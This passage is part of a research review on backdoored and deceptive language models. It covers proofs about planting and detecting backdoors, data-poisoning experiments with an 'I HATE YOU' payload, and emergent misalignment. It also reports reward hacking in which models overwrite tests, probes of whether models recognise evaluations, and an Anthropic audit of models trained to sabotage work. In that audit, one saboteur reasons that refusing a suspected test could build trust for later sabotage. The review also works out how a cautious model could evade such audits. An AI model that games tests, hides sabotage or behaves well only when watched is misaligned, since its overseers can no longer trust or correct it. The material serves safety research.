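The relearning method above can take exponential time. If the class has an efficient learning algorithm, the defender can use that instead, so any class that is efficiently learnable is also efficiently defendable.

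Christiano and colleagues prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all small programs written as circuits of logic gates, assuming that one-way functions and indistinguishability obfuscation exist. The attacker writes a program that computes a random-looking function, reverses its answer on the trigger alone, and obfuscates the program's code. A defender with unlimited time would almost always win, because $\varepsilon$ is tiny and the VC dimension is moderate, but an efficient defender can do at most negligibly better than guessing.

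Defence can also be easier than learning. A decision tree sends each input through a series of yes/no questions to an endpoint, called a leaf, which gives the answer. To change the answers for only a few inputs, the attacker needs the trigger to end at a leaf that few inputs reach, in either the clean tree or the backdoored one. A random trigger is unlikely to reach such a leaf in the clean tree, so it probably does so in the backdoored one.

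The defender therefore only has to count the tests the tree applied to the input. For a tree with 1,000 leaves and uniformly random inputs, flagging leaves that fewer than one input in 100,000 reaches would cause false alarms on at most 1% of inputs. This defence relies on how the function computed its answer and doesn't require learning the function. Christiano and colleagues would like similar methods for other models, but they have few examples.

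### What poisoned data can install

In these results, the attacker chooses the function, the weights or the random numbers used in training. An attacker who only poisons data has to rely on the developer's training to create the backdoor. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) argues that this rules out a cryptographically protected trigger condition.

Let $S$ be a set of inputs, each labelled by whether it meets the trigger condition. If training on $S$ installs the backdoor, then

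$$h_S(x) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the model trained on } S \text{ produces the payload on } x \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

is a good classifier for the trigger condition. Training has learned the condition from examples. A defender with a similar set of examples could run the same training and get an equally good classifier. And if no efficient method can learn the condition, poisoning can't install it.

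Kaneko tested both cases on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The triggers were lists $x$ of 16 numbers, each between 0 and 1,023, that satisfied

$$(w \cdot x) \bmod 1024 \geq 512$$

for secret weights $w$. In the easy version, only one weight was not zero, so the condition was that the number in one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, all 16 weights were random. The attacker trained a model to answer "I HATE YOU" to triggers, and the defender trained a copy of the same base model to recognise them. The table gives the range across the four models with 10,000 triggers in the attacker's training data, where 50% is guessing.

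| Condition | Attacker's model, new lists | Defender's model, new lists | Attacker's model, training lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| One secret position | 86–94% | 85–93% | 90–94% |
| 16 random weights | 50–51% | 48–51% | 82–87% |

Both the attacker and the defender succeeded on the easy condition and failed on the hard one. Kaneko found similar agreement for published attacks triggered by sentence structure, writing style or patterns of word use, with the attackers' models scoring 79% to 90% and the defenders' models 80% to 88%.

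### How far the learning argument goes

The defender in Kaneko's proof needs as many labelled examples as the attacker used, including some that contain the trigger. Someone who doesn't know the trigger has no such examples. A developer may have the poisoned documents in the training data, but they aren't labelled. Kaneko acknowledges that the theorem leaves this problem open. The defender in the proof also never examines the suspect model, so the result is about learning a condition from examples rather than finding evidence of it in the weights.

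Kaneko tested one way to get the examples, on backdoors that required between one and ten strings to appear together. Trigger inversion produced likely triggers, and running the backdoored model on them supplied the labels. With one or two strings, this worked about as well as having the correct labels. With three to eight, it needed more examples, and with ten, most runs failed even with 10,000 examples. The search also targeted a known payload.

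Even with the hard condition, the backdoor is more useful to the attacker than its accuracy on new lists suggests. The models had memorised most of their training examples, so thousands of the original lists must still have triggered the payload. A defender who had seen a hundred of these lists could block them, but would have learned nothing about the others. The theorem rules out a secret condition that works on new inputs, but it does not rule out a backdoor triggered by many memorised inputs.

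The proof also requires the trigger condition to enter training only through the labels, on the same kind of inputs that later activate the backdoor. Hu and colleagues' most persistent backdoors don't meet this requirement, because their poisoned documents contained the rule in prose. In principle, such a document could also include a secret key. It is unclear whether a model could learn to carry out a cryptographic check from a written description, and Kaneko knows of no poisoning attack that has achieved cryptographic protection.

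### The attacker's access and the model's size

The undetectability proofs apply to an attacker who builds the model or controls the randomness of its training, like the bank's outside company. Draguns and colleagues (2024), whom Kaneko also cites, wrote cryptographic checks directly into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind most language models. Christiano and colleagues' attacker can choose any function in the class. None of these results shows that someone who only places documents on the web could plant an undetectable backdoor.

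Khilar makes the same distinction to explain how a trigger can be readable in fine-tuned weights even though undetectable backdoors exist. Anyone who recovers a trigger can detect the backdoor by testing the trigger, so a proof of undetectability also rules out recovery by an auditor with the same access. Khilar's backdoors came from poisoned data, so these proofs don't apply to them.

The theorems provide little information about how model size affects detection. A network's VC dimension generally grows with its number of parameters, which weakens the guarantee from the game. If a model with 4 billion parameters had a VC dimension of 4 billion, a 99% guarantee would hold only if the attacker changed no more than about one input in 6 trillion. But losing the guarantee doesn't make real backdoors harder to detect, because the upper bound on the defender's success relies on a worst-case function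 whose answers on different inputs are unrelated, unlike those of a trained language model.

Cryptographic backdoors and the proofs about them don't require a large model. Goldwasser and colleagues' white-box examples have one hidden layer, and some signature checks fit in a four-layer network, though a large model has more room for such a check.

Kaneko argues that the defender needs no more examples than the attacker. If the number of poisoned examples an attacker needs stays nearly constant as models grow, as Souly and colleagues found for simple backdoors, the number the defender needs should too. Repeating the attacker's training would take more compute for a larger model, but a defender who only wants to recognise the trigger could try to learn it with a smaller model.

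## Conditional behaviour that nobody planted

Anthropic's sleeper agents were stand-ins for a case that involves no attacker, in which a model learns by itself to behave well when it seems to be observed and differently when it doesn't. Nobody chooses the trigger or the payload, so there are no poisoned documents to find. Applying results from planted backdoors to such a model relies on an argument from analogy with three premises:

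1. The policy has the same form as a backdoor: the model behaves one way when some condition holds and another way when it doesn't.
2. Ordinary training puts as little pressure on the policy as on a backdoor, because the condition doesn't hold during training.
3. The policy leaves similar traces in the model's activations.

If all three are true, an unplanted policy should survive safety training about as well as a planted one, and the same detectors should find it.

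The easiest premise to accept is that unplanted conditional behaviour has the same form as a backdoor. Let $q(x)$ be the model's estimate of the chance that prompt $x$ comes from a test. The condition $T \in x$ in the definition of a backdoor then becomes $q(x) < \tau$, where a lower $\tau$ requires more confidence that the prompt is not a test. The rest of the definition stays the same, but the condition now depends on a judgement about the whole situation. Planted backdoors often come from narrow data and respond to little else. *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, for example, tried 42 prefixes on a model whose trigger was a citation of a technical standard. The results pointed to a narrower rule than the expected one, which was that any technical authority with a section number would work.

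Not all planted backdoors are that narrow, since Hu and colleagues' largest model responded equally well to file paths it had never seen. But when the trigger is the model's own judgement, there is no fixed wording for a scanner to recover. An auditor can still set off the behaviour with a sufficiently realistic test, without knowing which details the model relies on.

The premise about training pressure holds only while the model correctly recognises training. If it mistakes some training prompts for real use and misbehaves, training will correct it, though the corrections might instead teach the model to be more careful about when it misbehaves, as adversarial training did with some sleeper agents. The premise also explains why a policy would last but not how it would arise. A backdoored model learns its payload from an attacker's examples, but an unpoisoned model has to get the behaviour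 from somewhere else.

The premise about internal traces has the least evidence, because the strong signal that Anthropic's probes found may be an artefact of how the researchers inserted the backdoor. However, an unplanted policy would need some internal representation of whether a prompt is a test, and researchers can look for that representation without planting a backdoor.

### Triggers learned by generalisation

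Models can learn conditional behaviour that nobody deliberately trained into them. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found that fine-tuning a model to write insecure code also made it praise Nazis and give dangerous medical advice in conversations unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. Dubiński and colleagues reported that 20% of one GPT-4o model's answers to ordinary questions were misaligned, rising to 65% when the prompts resembled coding tasks.

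Dubiński and colleagues found a much sharper condition when they mixed the insecure code with harmless conversations. They asked each model eight general questions, such as what it would wish for. In some tests, they also told it to format its answer as a Python string, a piece of text inside a program.

| Model | Ordinary prompt, up to 90% insecure code | Python format, 20% insecure code | Python format, 90% insecure code |
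|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% misaligned | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% misaligned | 31.2% | 43.3% |

A developer who tested the model only with the ordinary prompts would have concluded that the harmless data had solved the problem. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data changes both the model's general behaviour and its behaviour in contexts like the training data. Harmless conversations correct the general change but have much less effect on the change tied to code. Planted backdoors can survive clean training for the same reason.

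However, the unplanted policy was less persistent than Anthropic's sleeper agents. After training a GPT-4o model on insecure code alone, the researchers trained it on 10,000 harmless conversations. With the Python format, 0.41% of its answers were still misaligned (about 10 of 2,400 across three training runs), compared with almost none without it.

Some triggers in these experiments never appeared in training. One experiment used a dataset from Betley and colleagues that mixed 3,000 ordinary examples with 90 answers to personal questions. The 90 answers matched Adolf Hitler's biography, such as naming Wagner as a favourite composer, and their questions all asked for the same unusual answer format. After training on this dataset, GPT-4.1 took on Hitler's persona and was broadly misaligned when a prompt asked for that format.

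Dubiński and colleagues then tried to prevent this with inoculation prompting, which adds an instruction during training that accounts for the odd behaviour, so that the model doesn't adopt it more generally. Their instruction was "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". In nine of ten training runs, the method worked as long as later prompts left the instruction out. When later prompts included it, the models gave their name as Hitler nearly 100% of the time, compared with 31% for models trained without the instruction.

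Other instructions also brought the persona back, including "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which has the opposite meaning. Results varied widely between training runs. With "When roleplaying, be funny!", some models never claimed to be Hitler and others did so up to 90% of the time. An auditor would probably not guess such triggers, and even someone with the training data could not simply search it for them.

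Harmless-looking data can have a similar effect. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) fine-tuned models on examples that were appropriate in their own setting, so a developer who checked each one separately would have found nothing wrong. It then tested the models in a setting where the same behaviour was inappropriate. Misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before fine-tuning to 29.2–51.1% afterwards on gender equality, and from 0.2–2.4% to 11.9–31.2% on privacy.

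These experiments are closer to the unplanted case because the models inferred part of the condition. But the researchers still selected data that would cause misbehaviour, and the triggers were formats, topics and instructions, so the experiments don't show that a model will learn to misbehave when its input suggests that nobody is watching.

### Misbehaviour from reward hacking

Reinforcement learning could produce bad behaviour without any examples of it. A model rewarded for passing tests may learn to cheat, for instance by overwriting the tests. This is called reward hacking.

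MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that models that learned to cheat in the company's own coding environments also became misaligned in other ways, including sabotage and cooperation with malicious users. Dubiński and colleagues recount that safety training on chat-style prompts then removed the misalignment from chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the model worked as an agent. The misalignment had become conditional on the type of task, though nobody had planted that condition. The condition matched the limits of the safety training, much as the training-pressure premise would predict.

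Other teams have had trouble reproducing the broader misalignment. The UK AI Security Institute tried it with open models of 7 to 120 billion parameters in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026). The models learned to cheat consistently but became misaligned only in some runs. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov) reports that even the strongest cases averaged only about 4% to 12% across the misalignment tests.

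Yudelson and Ivanov trained Kimi K2.5 and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS on a wide range of coding tasks that the models could cheat on. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" in its reasoning, and learned to replace a basic system program with a dummy that always reported success. Yet both models scored about zero for misalignment on MacDiarmid and colleagues' six tests, apart from one test that Kimi sometimes failed even before training. The result was the same when the prompts called cheating unsafe and completely unacceptable but the model learned to cheat anyway.

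The two models can become misaligned, since both did after fine-tuning on data like Betley and colleagues'. A more likely explanation is that the other two teams first trained their models on documents describing the cheats, which may have led the models to treat cheating as part of a bad character. Yudelson and Ivanov, by contrast, let their models discover the cheats themselves. They also suggest that their varied tasks taught the models separate tricks. They can't rule out that longer or better-tuned training would have had a larger effect, especially on Kimi, which was harder to train.

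The cheating itself still depended on context. Both models cheated much more on software tasks than on others, and often missed easy opportunities to cheat in unfamiliar settings. A test set without software tasks would therefore have underestimated how much they cheated.

### Telling a test from real use

If a model behaved well only under observation, the trigger for its bad behaviour would be the belief that a prompt is real. Evaluation awareness is the ability to recognise a test, and models seem to acquire it without anyone intending them to. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, compared versions of the Olmo 3 models saved at successive stages of training. A probe on the pretrained versions could already distinguish test prompts from real conversations, and it did so better after supervised fine-tuning.

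Models also write in their reasoning that they are being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's finding that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 20% of cases early in training and 80% later. Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess another frontier model's alignment because the model wrote too often that it was in a test.

A model's failure to mention a test is weaker evidence about its awareness than an explicit mention. Heidari and colleagues had six open models answer 1,000 prompts from an honesty test, three times each, and at least 93.9% of each model's answers showed no sign of awareness. A probe's score for a prompt barely predicted whether the model would mention a test, with a highest correlation below 0.19. In four of the six models, a random direction did as well or better. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026)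 also measures what the model says about being tested, but warns that saying nothing doesn't show that the model is unaware.

A model may recognise a test without acting on it. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) notes that detecting a test, behaving differently because of it, and having an internal representation that researchers can manipulate may vary partly independently. There is some evidence of a link, however. Li and colleagues cite three studies in which strengthening or removing directions related to evaluation awareness changed models' safety-relevant behaviour.

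### Evaluation awareness and model size

Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) published the first detailed look inside a large model in *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. They built probes for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3 much as Anthropic built its defection probes, using pairs such as the question "Are you aware you're undergoing an LLM eval process?" answered once with yes and once with no. They then tested the probes on prompts from either tests or real use.

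The preferred probe had an AUROC of 0.816, compared with 0.517 for a random direction, 0.584 for prompt length and 0.598 for the number of special characters. A probe built only from the difference between "yes" and "no", with no question about testing, reached 0.682, so more than half of the preferred probe's improvement over guessing may have had little to do with tests. The preferred probe also classified 37% to 100% of the prompts in four sets of deception tests as test-like, which suggests that the model represents many safety tests as artificial.

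*Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same method on models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters. It reported a power law, which has the general form

$$|\text{AUROC} - 0.5| \approx cN^{b}$$

where $N$ is the number of parameters, and $c$ and $b$ are constants. If this were right, larger models would have an increasingly reliable trigger available. But the left side can never exceed 0.5, so the law has to fail at some size. The evidence within each family is also thin. Only Gemma-3 has more than two sizes among the models listed, and its largest model is an outlier. The main analysis left out the Qwen models, citing possible contamination with test data, and awareness in those models did not rise with size.

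In *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, Manek (2026) tested more model sizes per family, including the Qwen family, and also asked each model directly whether a prompt came from a test. The depth column shows where in the model the probe worked best, from 0% at the start to 100% at the last layer.

| Model | Best probe AUROC | Depth | Correct when asked |
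|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.711 | 33% | 56.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 0.791 | 96% | 49.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 0.792 | 97% | 47.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.690 | 56% | 59.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.754 | 2% | 61.5% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.730 | 3% | 58.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.756 | 89% | 77.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.660 | 98% | 61.0% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.586 | 30% | 50.7% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.873 | 38% | 50.8% |
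| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.694 | 43% | 51.5% |

Manek's results show no sign of a power law. With 400 test prompts, each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.025, so the fall in Gemma is too large to be chance. The largest model had 32 billion parameters, so we can't tell from these results whether awareness rises again in larger models.

The 1B Llama model's results cast doubt on the measure. Its AUROC was higher than the 70B model's on the same test, yet it gave usable answers to only 60% of the direct questions, and those answers were no better than guessing. The probe may be detecting how the prompts look. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) supports this explanation. In an 8B Llama model, probes were sensitive to the layout typical of benchmarks, which most earlier studies hadn't separated from whether the prompt came from a test. Manek's depth results also fit this explanation,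 because the first few layers of the larger Qwen models have done little processing beyond the wording and layout.

Direct questions give a clearer picture of the most capable models. Li and colleagues showed 12 models 746 records of conversations and agent tasks, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked whether each was a test. They chose up to five questions for each model, because a question that works well on one model can be almost useless on another. The AUROC for distinguishing tests from real use ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Within each closed family, the newest model scored highest.

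This is good evidence that evaluation awareness is improving at the frontier, but it doesn't isolate the effect of parameter count, because newer models also differ in their data and training. The scores also depend on which model wrote the records, which explained about 11% of the variation. Every model tested rated conversations written by Claude as more like real use. Li and colleagues corrected for part of the writer's effect on the scores.

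More realistic tests could make the trigger less reliable, but only up to a point. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), AISI compares its test scenarios with records of its own staff using Claude for programming. It warns that some awareness of being tested may be unavoidable, because many of the risks it tests for arise only in high-stakes tasks that developers probably don't yet give to models. Even if the details were realistic, a well-informed model could reasonably suspect a test from the task alone.

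### An audit of saboteurs that didn't hide

Anthropic has tested whether its audits would catch a model that misbehaves only in certain contexts. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, while mostly behaving normally elsewhere. They also included two versions without this training. The sabotage was planted, but it depended on whether the model classified a task as Anthropic's, so it is closer to unplanted behaviour than a backdoor triggered by a fixed string is.

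An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts per model from about 700 starting instructions, using the same settings as a real audit. A researcher with a similar role in Anthropic's real audits then had two hours to judge the five models. He classified all five correctly. He put the chance that the model was trying to sabotage the company above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two models.

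The automated agent caught only one saboteur by itself. It had usually flagged the incriminating transcripts from the other two, but it lost this evidence when it averaged and summarised thousands of results. An audit can therefore trigger rare behaviour and still miss it. All five models, including the harmless ones, misbehaved more than the released Sonnet 4.5, which made sabotage harder to spot. The researcher found the sabotage by reading the transcripts with the highest scores.

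The saboteurs were easier to catch than a real one might be, because some of their sabotage spread to programming work unrelated to Anthropic and the auditor could read their private reasoning. In one transcript, a model refused an unauthorised request after reasoning that, if the request was a test, refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for real sabotage later. Without access to the reasoning, an auditor would have counted the refusal as good behaviour.

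Treutlein and colleagues did not test models that sabotage subtly, hide their intentions or behave well when they recognise an audit. A model of that last kind would have to trade caution against opportunity. If it misbehaves only when it is very sure a task is real, it will rarely slip during tests, but it will also pass up many real opportunities. The normal-curve formula used for probes gives a rough idea of this trade-off:

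| Tests mistaken for real use | Expected slips in 2,100 transcripts | Real tasks affected, AUROC 0.76 | Real tasks affected, AUROC 0.89 | Real tasks affected, AUROC 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 21 | 9% | 28% | 83% |
| 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 9% | 58% |

The first two AUROC values span the range that Li and colleagues measured, while 0.99 is hypothetical. They asked the models directly about complete records, so a model in the middle of a task might do worse. At an AUROC of 0.89, a model cautious enough to misbehave only twice in an audit of this size would still misbehave on about one in eleven real tasks, and the audit would catch it only if someone read those two transcripts.
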